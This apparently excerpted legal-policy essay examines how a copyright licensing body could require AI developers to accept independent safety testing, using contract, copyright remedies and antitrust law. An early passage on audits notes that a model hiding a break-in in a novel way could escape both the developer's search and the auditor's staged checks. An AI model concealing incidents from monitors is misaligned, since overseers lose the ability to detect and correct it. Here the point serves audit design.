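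Evaluators also tend to get limited access, information and time. A certificate based on three days with the public version of a model is much weaker evidence than one based on 20 business days with the version that has the fewest safeguards, so the licence should require the certificate to state the length of access and the version tested. The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. That is hard to satisfy if the developer is the evaluator's main customer, so it matters a good deal who appoints and pays the evaluator.

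Auditors are better equipped to check the less ambitious conditions. Computer security auditors already inspect access records and stage attacks for banks and hospitals, and comparing an incident log with a file of notices takes ordinary audit skills. The new difficulty is the number of records. Suppose a developer has records of 2 billion runs, 20 of which contain a break-in. An auditor who read 100,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the break-ins.

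The auditor should instead test the developer's search by secretly planting staged break-ins among the records. If the search finds all 20 staged break-ins, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of incidents like them, since a search with a lower rate would find all 20 less than 5% of the time. This result covers only the kinds of incident that the auditor thought to stage. A model that concealed a break-in in some new way might still escape both the search and the audit, so the certificate should list the kinds of incident the auditor staged.

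## Write the conditions so that a breach has consequences

A developer that skips a safety test it agreed to run has broken a contract, but it has not necessarily infringed anyone's copyright. An American court normally awards only the other side's losses for breach of contract. Authors lose nothing when a developer skips a test, so the award could be close to zero. For infringement, the court can award the infringer's profits, or up to $150,000 per work without proof of loss, and can order the copying to stop. A licensing body should therefore draft its terms so that repeatedly ignoring them becomes infringement.

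### Conditions and covenants

American courts sort licence terms into conditions and covenants. A condition limits the permission itself, so a licensee that breaks it is using the work without permission and may be infringing copyright. A covenant is a promise made alongside the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

The Federal Circuit's decision in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) gives licensors the most hope. Robert Jacobsen managed a group that gave away software for programming the chips in model trains. Its licence let anyone change and redistribute the code, "provided that" they marked their changes and met certain other terms. Jacobsen accused a commercial rival, Matthew Katzer, of using the group's files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a record of the changes. The trial court treated the terms as covenants and refused to order Katzer to stop.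 The Federal Circuit reversed that reading, partly because "provided that" typically signals a condition under California law. The judges also thought such terms might be meaningless unless courts could enforce them by order, since the harm from a missing notice is hard to value in money. The harm from a missing safety test would be hard to value for the same purpose.

The Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) suggests that putting "provided that" in front of every safety condition would not let a licensing body sue for copyright infringement over any breach. That court's rulings bind federal trial courts in California, where many large developers are based. Blizzard's terms for the online game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play the game automatically. MDY sold a bot called Glider to about 120,000 customers. A computer running the game copies it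 into memory, so Blizzard argued that playing with a bot was unlicensed copying and that MDY was liable for encouraging it. The trial court agreed and entered a $6.5 million judgment on this and other claims.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the copyright claim. Nothing in Blizzard's terms made permission to play depend on obeying the ban, and courts read ambiguous terms as covenants where they can. Even an explicit condition would have failed, because the court also required "a nexus between the condition and the licensor's exclusive rights of copyright", which are rights over acts such as copying, adapting and distributing a work. Without that requirement, it warned, a copyright owner could turn "any disfavored conduct" into infringement. The court borrowed an example from an earlier case. A licence allows one copy of a book but forbids the licensee to read the last ten pages. A licensee who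 makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, but one who reads the last ten pages only breaks a contract, because copyright does not cover reading.

Jacobsen's terms would pass this test, because they governed how people modified and distributed his code.

### Two clauses compared

Suppose a licence lets the invented developer train on the corpus provided that it releases no model without independent testing. The developer trains a model in spring and releases it untested in autumn. It did all its copying in spring, when it had permission. Releasing the model does not copy any book unless the model itself contains copies, a claim that the Munich court accepted in GEMA's case and the High Court in London rejected in Getty's. A court that followed *MDY* would probably treat skipping the test like reading the last ten pages, as a breach of contract but not copyright infringement.

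The body could instead try to license copying only for models that an outsider will test. Licences often limit the purpose of a use. The Ninth Circuit cited the example of a hotel whose licence ruled out visual accompaniment, and which infringed by performing songs alongside scenes from films. But a test done months later does not change the copying in the way that the scenes changed the performance. The body could keep this argument as a fallback, but it shouldn't build a scheme on it.

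"No copying of the corpus after suspension" is a much safer term, because a developer that breaks it is copying the works without permission, which copyright forbids. The body can still use this term to enforce safety if the developer promises to test and breaking that promise entitles the body to suspend the licence. Any copying after the suspension is then infringement. The developer can dispute whether the body was entitled to suspend, but not whether copying is one of copyright's exclusive rights.

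All this fails if a court considers the training fair use, because the developer then needs no permission to copy. In that case, the testing promise may be the more useful term. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright does not protect. A developer could extend that argument to a ban on copying that fair use allows. The argument would be harder to use against a promise to test a model, which has nothing to do with copying. A licence should therefore contain both terms.

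A body could also tie the safety condition to payment. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that a licensee who keeps using a work without paying arguably infringes, even though non-payment has no other link to the exclusive rights. A body could set the fee at $65 million and take off $15 million for a developer that files a testing certificate. A developer that filed nothing and paid $50 million would then have underpaid, and so arguably infringed. This argument rests on one cautious footnote, and the discount would still create the awkward incentives that any discount does.

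The licence should also say that it grants permission to copy. In *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, Smith (2025), who sees these deals from the publishers' side as general counsel of the News/Media Alliance, reports that some developers try to license only "access to" works, to hedge against the legal uncertainty. After a suspension, a developer that had paid only for access could argue that it had lost a delivery service and never needed permission to copy.

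European law may be a little more favorable to such conditions. Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, examine share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. In their analysis, a licensee who ignores such a term loses permission to use the work and infringes copyright. But copyright already covers the sharing of adapted works, so their analysis doesn't settle whether breaching a term about safety tests would have the same effect. They also warn that a data-mining exception can defeat share-alike terms altogether.

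### Copyright misuse

A badly chosen condition can make the copyright itself unenforceable in the United States. Under the defence of copyright misuse, a court there will not enforce a copyright while its owner uses it to control matters outside the copyright.

The Fourth Circuit's *Lasercomb America, Inc. v. Reynolds* (1990) shows how severe the defence can be. Lasercomb made software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard boxes. Its standard licence barred customers from developing their own die-making software for 99 years. One customer, Holiday Steel, made three unauthorised copies of the program, then sold a near-duplicate under its own name. It also told Lasercomb that it was using anti-copying devices that it had removed. Lasercomb still lost its infringement claim, though it kept its fraud claim. The defence applied even though Holiday Steel had never signed the licence with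 the 99-year ban, because another customer had.

One bad clause in a collective body's standard licence could therefore give a defence to every developer that copies the corpus, including those that never took a licence. Calling the clause a covenant would not help, because the ban in Lasercomb was also an ordinary promise. It is less clear whether the body's misuse would count against a novelist who sued over her own book, but a developer would certainly argue that it did.

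In *Practice Management Information Corporation v. American Medical Association* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that the association had misused its copyright in a set of codes for more than six thousand medical procedures. The association had let a federal health agency use the codes free, and the agency had promised not to use any competing system. A publisher that wanted to print the codes raised misuse as a defense and did not have to prove a breach of antitrust law. The association said it had not insisted on exclusivity, but the court considered it irrelevant which side had asked for it. Likewise, a developer's agreement to a safety condition would not protect the condition from a misuse defense, even if the developer had proposed it.

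Loeb & Loeb's *Altmayer-Pizzorno v. L-Soft International, Inc* (2008) summarises a later ruling that the misuse defence fails once the owner has abandoned the practice and its effects have faded. A body that lost on misuse could therefore drop the condition and eventually enforce its members' rights again, though perhaps not against copying in the meantime.

Both cases involved restraints on competition, but Disney's licence for its film trailers restricted speech instead, barring websites that showed them from criticising Disney or the entertainment industry. In *Video Pipeline Inc v. Buena Vista Home Entertainment Inc* (2003), the Third Circuit accepted that misuse might extend to terms that restrict expression. It rejected the defence because the licensees could still criticise Disney on other sites, and because Disney did not have to license its trailers "willy-nilly regardless of the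 content displayed".

A developer would argue that a safety condition is misuse because owning the copyright in a novel doesn't give the owner a say in how a company tests software. It could add that a body representing thousands of publishers has far more power than Lasercomb did, and that delaying a model's release keeps a useful product from the public. The Fourth Circuit objected to the 99-year ban partly because it deprived the public of the work of Lasercomb's customers. The Third Circuit accepted that misuse can extend beyond restraints on competition, and there is no obvious reason to limit that extension to restraints on speech.

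The body would answer that its condition leaves the developer free to compete with anyone and to use any other text. An author may refuse a licence for any reason, and a conditional licence gives the public more than a refusal. Disney could control what its trailers appeared alongside, and authors could claim similar control over models trained on their books. Some safety conditions also protect the works directly, such as a rule that the developer must secure its copy of the corpus.

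The body seems to have the better argument if its condition covers only models trained on the corpus, because the developer can then build other models as it likes, much as Disney's licensees could write what they liked elsewhere. A condition that covers every model the developer makes is harder to defend. The incident-reporting clause drafted earlier does cover every model, because a break-in is just as harmful whether or not the model was trained on the corpus. Narrowing the clause would make a finding of copyright misuse less likely but would leave out models trained without the corpus. That gap might be small for a large developer that puts licensed text into its main training mix.

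No court appears to have ruled on misuse in a case about safety conditions. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* notes that the trial judge in Thomson Reuters' case against Ross quickly dismissed a misuse defence, but that case did not involve such conditions.

### After the model has learned

Suspending access stops further copying of the corpus but does not remove what a model learned from earlier copies. The developer needs the corpus during training, but much of the danger comes later, when it releases the model. The licensing body therefore has the least left to withhold when a condition about release applies.

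A licensing body could deliver the corpus in stages, each after a new certificate. Developers want their data before a long training run starts, but the medical text that improved scores in the experiment by Fan and colleagues was added in the last stage of training. A body with specialist material could therefore hand over its general text at signing and keep the most valuable part until the developer had shown that its testing programme was in place. This check would still come before the final tests, which require the finished model.

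If licences are renewed yearly, the body can decline to renew without proving a breach, unless some other law obliges it to license. Developers will probably want longer terms, since several of the deals Smith lists, such as Meta's with Reuters and OpenAI's with Condé Nast, run for several years. STIM's rule that each retraining needs a new licence has a similar effect to yearly renewal, but without a fixed date.

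Cutting off updates puts pressure on companies whose retrieval products depend on daily news, but a model already trained on a 1990s novel doesn't need an updated copy.

The body can enforce all these measures by keeping the files, and American law may help if a developer tries to get around a block. Blizzard's Warden software detected bots and disconnected the players using them. The Ninth Circuit found MDY liable for selling a way past Warden, under a statute against bypassing access controls, even though playing with a bot was not copyright infringement. The court also accepted that an access control can let someone in and later shut them out, as a suspended account would. However, another appeals court had already read the statute more narrowly.

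A licence for continued use goes further by having the developer agree that it needs permission, or must keep paying, for as long as it runs a model trained on the corpus. Copyright supports that agreement if the model contains copies of the works; otherwise, the body can rely only on the developer's promise.

Finally, the body could ask a court to order the developer to delete the model. American copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, but a model trained before the suspension came from licensed copying, so it may not be infringing. Even if the developer trained the model after the suspension, a judge would hesitate to destroy a product that earns $5 billion a year because of a dispute over a $50 million licence. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy pirated files, not models. The clearest American examples of model deletion come from consumer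 protection. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Blizzard's terms required players to destroy their copies of the game when their licence ended, but a model is not as plainly a copy of the corpus.

| Measure | What the developer loses | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staged delivery | The text it has not yet received | Contract, with some support from the law on access controls |
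| Yearly renewal | Permission to copy after the end date | Copyright, if training needs permission |
| Access to updates | New material | Contract, with some support from the law on access controls |
| Licence for continued use | The right to run the model free | Copyright if the model contains copies, otherwise contract alone |
| Deletion | The model | Statute for infringing copies, but untested for a model trained under licence. Otherwise contract alone |

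### Fine-tuned models, distilled models and customers

A developer could try to avoid the consequences of a breach by making a new model from the old one. It might fine-tune the old model, or distil it, which means training another model on its outputs. The distilled model may never have been trained on the corpus itself, so copyright gives the body little control over it unless the outputs repeat passages from the works.

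A licence can hold the developer that signed it to its conditions by defining the licensed models broadly enough. Szkalej and Senftleben found that Creative Commons licences, the best-known share-alike licences, do this badly because their terms attach to "adapted material", and it is doubtful whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of the works in its training data. They suggest a tailor-made licence that permits developers to train in return for a promise to share the trained model on the same terms. A safety licence could likewise name fine-tuned and distilled models, so that its coverage would not depend on how courts define an adaptation.

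Contracts mostly bind only the people who made them, whereas a copyright is "a right against the world", in the words of a judgment quoted in *MDY*. Henderson and Lemley apply this distinction to the terms that developers attach to their own models. If a customer posts a model's answers online and someone else trains on them, the person training on them hasn't agreed to the developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley also think that developers probably have no copyright in a model's weights or outputs, which would leave only contract law to enforce the terms. When they wrote, no developer had sued to enforce such terms, even though people were using open image models to make sexual pictures of others without consent, in plain breach of the licence. The City Attorney of San Francisco did sue over such images, but as a public authority and not under any licence.

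A collective body is better placed than these developers at the start of the chain, because its members do own copyright in their books and articles. Further along, it has the same problem. Szkalej and Senftleben propose solving it with a chain of contracts, in which the developer must impose the terms on its customers, who must impose them on theirs. The chain breaks as soon as someone doesn't pass the terms on, and Jewitt and colleagues found how often that happens with model licences.

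Legislation can strengthen such a chain. According to Henderson and Lemley, California's AI Transparency Act requires makers of generative AI systems to include hidden labels in their systems' output and to make licensees keep the labelling working. If a maker discovers that a licensee has disabled the labelling, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system. A licensing body could copy the 96-hour deadline into its agreements, but it could not impose duties on people who had never signed one.

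Henderson and Lemley don't regret that these terms are weak, because they think that private rules on acceptable use discourage good-faith research and restrict competition, and that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid. That is a fair objection to safety conditions too. A licensing body can reduce the problem by using only terms that add outside scrutiny, such as testing, and leaving out any that would stop customers from studying a model or building a competing one.

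### Remedies in order

The body should start with a written notice that identifies the breach and the evidence for it. If the notice is vague, the licensee can argue that the time to fix the problem never began.

The cure period, which is the time allowed to fix a breach, has to suit the duty that was breached. CLA's business licence allows 14 days, which is enough to delete a file but not to carry out 20 business days of independent testing. If a developer skips a test, the licensing body could require it to stop supplying new customers and hire a tester within 14 days, and to complete the test within 60 days of the notice. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot take them back, so a cure period would achieve little in that case.

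If the body suspends access without good grounds, it is itself in breach, and the developer may claim its losses. If the body knows of a breach but keeps delivering files and accepting the fee, a court may decide that it has waived its objection. A finding by the outside assessor gives the body some protection against suspending wrongly, and a fixed timetable helps to prevent a waiver.

Agreed damages are a sum set in the contract that the developer pays for a breach. They are appealing because the authors' actual loss is so hard to show, but American courts refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of loss. The body could probably justify $2 million if investigating a breach and paying for a new assessment would cost about that much, but it would have more trouble justifying $100 million for a skipped test.

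An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge will find it easier to forbid copying than to supervise a safety programme, which is another reason to base the claim on copying after suspension. Even then, the court may refuse an injunction. The Federal Circuit noted that courts in California had presumed serious harm once a copyright owner showed a likely infringement, but that a Supreme Court patent case had cast doubt on this presumption. After Jacobsen won his appeal, the trial court again refused him an injunction because he had no evidence of harm. The body should therefore record any harm from unlicensed copying, such as licence sales lost when developers see a suspended rival carry on as before.

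An infringement claim is the heaviest remedy. If a suspended developer copied 1,000 works, statutory damages could range from $750,000 to $150 million, though the top of the range applies only to wilful infringement. American law generally allows these damages only for works registered with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, and many foreign authors never register. Only someone who owns an exclusive right can sue, so a body with non-exclusive mandates needs members willing to be plaintiffs. It should get several members with registered works to agree to this before it signs its first licence.

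### A clause on suspension

A body could put these remedies together as follows:

1. The Licensee may copy the Works to train Covered Models, but only while this licence is in force and not suspended. It has no permission to copy the Works at any other time.
2. A Covered Model is a model that the Licensee trains on the Works, or makes by fine-tuning a Covered Model or training on its outputs.
3. The Licensee promises not to release a Covered Model until the Assessor has certified that the independent testing described in the Schedule took place.
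4. If the Assessor finds that the Licensee has broken this promise, the Licensor may send a notice describing the breach and the evidence. Within 14 days of the notice, the Licensee must stop supplying the model to new customers and appoint a tester. Within 60 days, it must file the certificate.
5. If the Licensee misses either deadline, or has published the model's weights, the Licensor may suspend this licence by a further notice. The Licensee must then stop copying the Works at once and delete its copies within ten days. The suspension ends when the Assessor certifies that the Licensee has put the breach right as far as it can.
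6. During a suspension and after this licence ends, the Licensee must go on paying the yearly fee for as long as it runs any Covered Model.
7. For each suspension, the Licensee must pay $2 million, which is the parties' estimate of what the breach will cost the Licensor in investigation and reassessment.
8. The Licensor may ask a court to stop any copying during a suspension, and the owners of the Works may sue over it as infringement.
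9. The Licensee must require anyone who receives the weights of a Covered Model to accept paragraph 3 for any version they release and to pass it on. It must end their permission within 96 hours of learning that they have broken it.
10. If a court refuses to enforce part of this clause, the rest continues.

If the invented developer released an untested model on 1 March and received a notice on 10 March, it would have until 24 March to hire a tester and until 9 May to file the certificate. Twenty business days of testing could end around 21 April, leaving more than two weeks for the report.

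Paragraph 6 would change the body's position most. The body could suspend a developer without members losing the fee, because the developer would still owe the $50 million a year and would get no new text until it spent the $15 million on testing. If the developer refused to pay, the body could sue for a debt, which is much simpler than proving harm from a missing test. But where the model contains no copies, the body could enforce the paragraph only as a contract term, and the developer will try to limit it to a year or two. The body should probably accept a limit if the alternative is losing the paragraph, because two years of fees would still be $100 million, enough to pay members while the body argued its case.

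## Test the plan against competition law

A publisher can usually refuse to license books to a developer whose safety record it dislikes, but several publishers that agree to refuse together may break the law. American law lets a single business choose its customers unless it refuses to deal with some of them to gain or protect a monopoly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Lawyers call an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone a group boycott.

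The law treats one publisher's refusal differently from an agreement among publishers to refuse, because only in the first case can the developer buy from the publisher's rivals. A safety condition tempts publishers to act together. In the invented developer's case, a publisher with 5% of the corpus would account for $2.5 million of the $50 million fee. If it alone demanded $15 million of testing, its works would cost the developer $17.5 million, seven times as much, and the developer would probably do without them.

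Founders can't avoid the problem by setting up the body as a separate company. The teams of America's National Football League did that to license their logos, and in 2000 they let the company grant Reebok an exclusive licence for hats. A hat maker that lost its licence sued. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the teams were still separate businesses making a joint decision, so Section 1 applied.

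A private plaintiff that wins such a case in the United States can recover three times its losses, so a boycott that cost the invented developer $100 million in profit could cost the publishers $300 million, equal to six years of the developer's licence fees. The developer could collect the whole sum from one large publisher, which would have no right to make the others contribute.

The plan's legality depends largely on which test a court applies. Courts condemn some agreements, such as ordinary price-fixing, without asking about their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to competition.

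### Why the blanket licence survived

A collective licensing body sets one price for works whose owners compete with each other, which looks a lot like price-fixing. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979). Two music bodies, ASCAP and BMI, sold broadcasters blanket licences that together covered about four million compositions. The television network CBS, which had bought these licences since the late 1940s, sued, and a federal appeals court held that the licences were automatically illegal.

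The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It pointed out that thousands of composers could not negotiate with thousands of users or catch the ones who didn't pay. A blanket licence also gave immediate access to everything in the collection, which no composer could sell alone. The Court therefore saw the licence as partly a new product, and somebody had to set its price.

The composers' freedom to sell individually also mattered. A consent decree (a court order agreed with the government) limited ASCAP to non-exclusive rights from its members. The trial court found that nothing stopped CBS from going to composers directly, so CBS "had a real choice". The Supreme Court sent the case back for consideration under the rule of reason, without declaring the licence lawful. The appeals court then upheld the licence because CBS could realistically have bought its music elsewhere.

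A body that licenses books for training could defend its single fee in a similar way, but this would be harder because there are only a few large developers. The Court thought the need for a blanket licence was less obvious for three television networks than for thousands of radio stations and nightclubs.

The safety condition needs a separate defence. The Court accepted a joint price because nobody could sell a blanket licence without one, but a body can sell a licence without a testing requirement. A rule that the developer must secure its copy of the corpus is easier to justify, since publishers might not hand over their files otherwise.

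This casts doubt on two of the remedies suggested earlier for publishers that undercut the body. An exclusive mandate would remove the choice CBS had to buy directly from rights holders. A clause on most-favoured terms would allow direct purchases but subject them to the same tests, which is close to an agreement among competitors not to deal with any developer that refuses the tests.

The Court said in a footnote that ASCAP's members would hardly break the law if ASCAP stopped licensing and only pursued infringers. A licensing body could therefore pool its members' money for lawsuits over unlicensed training with less legal risk than if it organised a joint refusal to license.

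### Boycotts for a good cause

Dress designers in the 1930s ran a scheme uncomfortably similar to a licensing body with safety conditions, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The Guild's 176 manufacturers wanted to stop cheap copies of their designs, which neither copyright nor patents protected, so they refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the threat of being refused supply. The Guild sent its members white cards naming the retailers that cooperated and red cards naming those that didn't.

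The Guild also enforced its rules thoroughly. Its employees inspected shops, tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, and auditors checked members' books. It fined one member $1,500 and warned that the next violation would cost $5,000. The boycott worked, at least for a while. Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week* reports that copying fell by 75% for dresses priced around $16.75.

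The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the Guild. The members sold more than 60% of American women's garments wholesaling at $10.75 or more, so most shops needed them. The Court called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency, which prescribes rules", with its own trials and punishments. The Guild had wanted to present evidence that its programme protected manufacturers, workers, shops and customers, but the Court held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case, could refuse to hear it. The Court added that the members could not have combined to suppress copying even if it had been unlawful in every state.

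A licensing body would reply that its members own copyrights and that it isn't trying to destroy a competitor. Owning copyrights helps only if the developer needs permission to train. The claim about competitors may conflict with the body's own copyright case. If rightsholders prove that AI-written books reduce their sales, they also prove that developers compete with them and that a licence condition delaying a new model protects their income.

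Calling the condition a safety measure doesn't remove the competition-law problem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a trade association could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous.

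Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, explained to fellow surveyors and engineers that the ruling left everyone free not to bid but barred the society from forbidding its members to bid. Likewise, each publisher may decide not to license an untested model, but a licensing body takes a much bigger risk if it forbids its members to license one.

In the 1970s, a group of Indiana dentists agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to decide whether to pay for treatment. The dentists said that an X-ray alone could mislead an insurer and so harm patients. In *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Indiana Fed'n of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the agreement under the rule of reason rather than condemning it automatically. The Court said that it generally reserved automatic condemnation for boycotts in which firms with market power pressure suppliers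 or customers not to deal with a competitor.

A safety boycott would probably get the same gentler treatment as the dentists' agreement, since it need not aim to stop anyone from dealing with a competitor. The dentists still lost, because the U.S. Supreme Court found that their agreement had no benefit to competition and held that concern for "quality of care" did not justify withholding information that insurers wanted. The FTC did not have to define a market or prove that the agreement had raised prices.

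The dentists' federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson. A licensing body with most of the publishers in one narrow field would have the same kind of power in that field. That coverage also makes a corpus hard to replace, so a body's legal risk grows with its bargaining power.

### Could the body call its refusal a political protest?

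The US Constitution protects some boycotts. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped shopping at white-owned businesses to demand desegregation and fair hiring. The merchants sued for lost earnings. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott.

Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited that protection in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to stop taking cases until the city paid them more. The courts could hardly function without them, and the city gave in. The lawyers said that low pay led to poor defence work, which may well have been true. The Court still treated the boycott as an ordinary restraint of trade because its undisputed aim was "to gain an economic advantage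 for those who agreed to participate".

A body that asks for $50 million and safety tests resembles the lawyers more than the shoppers. Authors would have a better claim if they refused all AI licences, at any price, until Congress required safety testing. But they would have no licence to attach a condition to, and the evidence of lost sales would still suggest that they gained from the refusal.

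Publishers would face much less antitrust risk if they jointly lobbied Congress to require independent testing than if they required it in a joint licence. Competitors may generally campaign together for a law, even one that helps them.

### The clothing licence that the Justice Department cleared

The best precedent for a safety condition is the Designated Suppliers Program, a set of model licence terms for clothes that carry the names of American universities. The universities license companies such as Nike to sell these clothes, and students had long protested about conditions in the factories. The Worker Rights Consortium, a non-profit with about 180 affiliated colleges and universities, designed the terms and asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

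Nova's *Designated Suppliers Program* (2008) told the universities that the department would not clear the plan and that the consortium was withdrawing its request. Nova predicted that a later administration would be more sympathetic. The consortium applied again under President Obama, and its lawyers, Baker & Miller, set out the revised plan in *Designated Suppliers Program for University-Licensed Products* (2011). The department's answer was dated one day after that letter, so the two sides had presumably settled the details beforehand. Nova's *Designated Suppliers Program* (2012) described "modest revisions" made following the department's guidance.

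A clothing company that accepted the terms had to buy a set share of its university clothing from approved factories, under contracts of at least three years. It had to pay those factories enough to cover a living wage, which the consortium expected to average three times the local rate. The factories had to respect workers' right to organise, and the clothing had to carry a label describing the conditions to shoppers. The consortium estimated that retail prices would rise by 1% to 6%.

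But each university would decide alone whether to join, which licences should contain the terms and what to do about a breach. Baker & Miller promised that there would be no collective action against a university that stayed out or a company that refused the terms. The consortium would inspect factories and report to the universities, but it could not cancel anyone's licence. Companies and factories could appeal its findings to an independent panel.

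Pozen (2011), as acting head of the department's Antitrust Division, replied that the department had no present intention to challenge the plan. She wrote that the terms were optional for each university and company and were unlikely to have much effect on competition in licensing or clothing sales, and that the factories were a tiny part of the labour market. She added that the plan could also help competition "in a new area", because shoppers would be able to choose clothes with a credible assurance about how workers were treated. She did not weigh the workers' welfare against any harm to competition.

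The table compares the facts in the letter and the request with those of a data licensing body.

| Fact about the universities' plan | Would a data licensing body share it? |
|---|---|
| Each university chose whether to use the terms | Only if each member opts in separately |
| Each university negotiated and enforced its own licences | Not if the body sells one licence on one set of terms |
| Universities' products had little overlap in customers | Often not, because similar articles can replace each other in training |
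| The plan affected a tiny part of the labour market | Not if the body covers most of a field |
| Universities did not compete with clothing companies | Doubtful for news publishers and novelists |
| The monitor reported breaches but could not punish them | Yes, if the assessor only certifies |
| A label gave shoppers a new choice | Possibly, if certified models carry a label that customers value |

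Most of the facts that made the universities' plan easy to clear therefore don't apply to a standard collective licence with a compulsory safety condition. The licensing body could recreate some of them by copying how universities already worked. According to Baker & Miller, many used a commercial agent, the Collegiate Licensing Company, to handle royalties and the use of their trademarks. The same licences included the universities' labour codes, but each university had adopted its own code, and separate organisations investigated breaches. A data licensing body could similarly sell permission to copy all its members' works and attach a safety condition only to the works of members that asked for one.

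### Article 101 in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It expressly covers decisions by associations of businesses, so it would apply to a licensing body's rules. Some agreements, called restrictions by object, are so plainly harmful that the authorities need not prove any effect on competition. Collective boycotts usually fall into this category.

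*Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013) is the closest European case to a safety boycott. Three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them. One bank argued that Akcenta was operating in Slovakia without the required licence. The Court of Justice found this irrelevant because enforcing the law is a job for public authorities. Publishers that jointly cut off a developer for breaking an AI safety law should expect the same answer.

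Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. A licensing body would have to prove all four. It could argue that testing makes AI products better and that their users benefit. Showing that the restrictions are indispensable would be harder, since a developer would point out that the EU's AI Act already lets regulators demand safety work from developers of the largest models.

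The Court of Justice has also allowed some private rules that serve a public interest, without requiring an exemption. In *Wouters* (2002), it upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably think the rule was necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their bans for doping. The Court applied the same approach, asking whether the rules pursued a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary, and ruled against the swimmers.

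The Court narrowed the *Wouters* defence, which had looked promising for safety conditions, in three sports cases on 21 December 2023. In one, the International Skating Union had threatened skaters with long bans if they took part in competitions it hadn't approved. The Court held that *Wouters* cannot justify a restriction by object, which has to qualify for exemption under Article 101(3) instead.

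A body would therefore have to show that its condition was not a disguised boycott before it could rely on *Wouters*. Even then, its position would be weaker than the Dutch bar's, because the bar had a legal duty to regulate lawyers, while nobody has asked copyright bodies to regulate AI. The Court also rejected a safety argument in *API* (2014). Italy had defended minimum prices for road haulage, set by a body made up mainly of industry representatives, as a way to keep lorries safe. The Court said that rules on working hours and speed would protect road users with less harm to competition.

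The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are a little more encouraging. They treat joint sustainability standards as unlikely to harm competition if, among other things, businesses are free to stay out and the standard does not raise prices significantly. They define sustainability broadly but were not written with AI testing in mind, so it would be risky to assume they cover it.

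### Proposed exemptions in Washington

The US Congress could remove the problem with an antitrust exemption. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), published on 20 March, recommends that Congress consider letting rightsholders "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers, without incurring antitrust liability". The recommendation has no legal force.

An antitrust exemption for agreements on "compensation" would probably not cover a safety condition, because the word ordinarily means payment and American courts read such exemptions narrowly. The exemption would let publishers agree to ask for 1% of revenue, but it would not clearly let them agree to refuse a developer that offered the full 1% and skipped its tests. A discount for testing is harder to classify. If the body took $15 million off a $65 million fee for developers that test, it could describe the arrangement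 as a matter of payment, while a developer that didn't test would call the difference a fine for skipping the tests.

Elsewhere, the framework opposes a new federal rulemaking body for AI and says that states should not regulate AI development, so the administration is unlikely to have meant publishers to regulate it. The framework also says that legislation on collective bargaining should not address when developers need a licence. An exemption would therefore not help a licensing body if developers could already use its works without permission.

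The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2021, which never passed, proposed a broader exemption that would have let news publishers jointly withhold their content from large online platforms. The bill required the negotiations to cover more than price, but they had to relate to matters such as the quality, accuracy and attribution of news. Supporters of safety conditions would need a bill that explicitly lets publishers withhold works jointly and specifies the safety terms they may ask for.

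Houghton (2026), in *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers*, reported that Representative Deborah Ross had reintroduced the Protect Working Musicians Act, which would let independent artists and labels bargain collectively with AI developers and streaming services over licensing. The Recording Academy, the American Federation of Musicians and more than a dozen other groups support it. Licensing terms could include more than payment, so the bill might give a music body more room to negotiate safety conditions than the White House's wording would. But it would not protect novelists or newspapers, and its supporters are seeking better pay rather than safer models.

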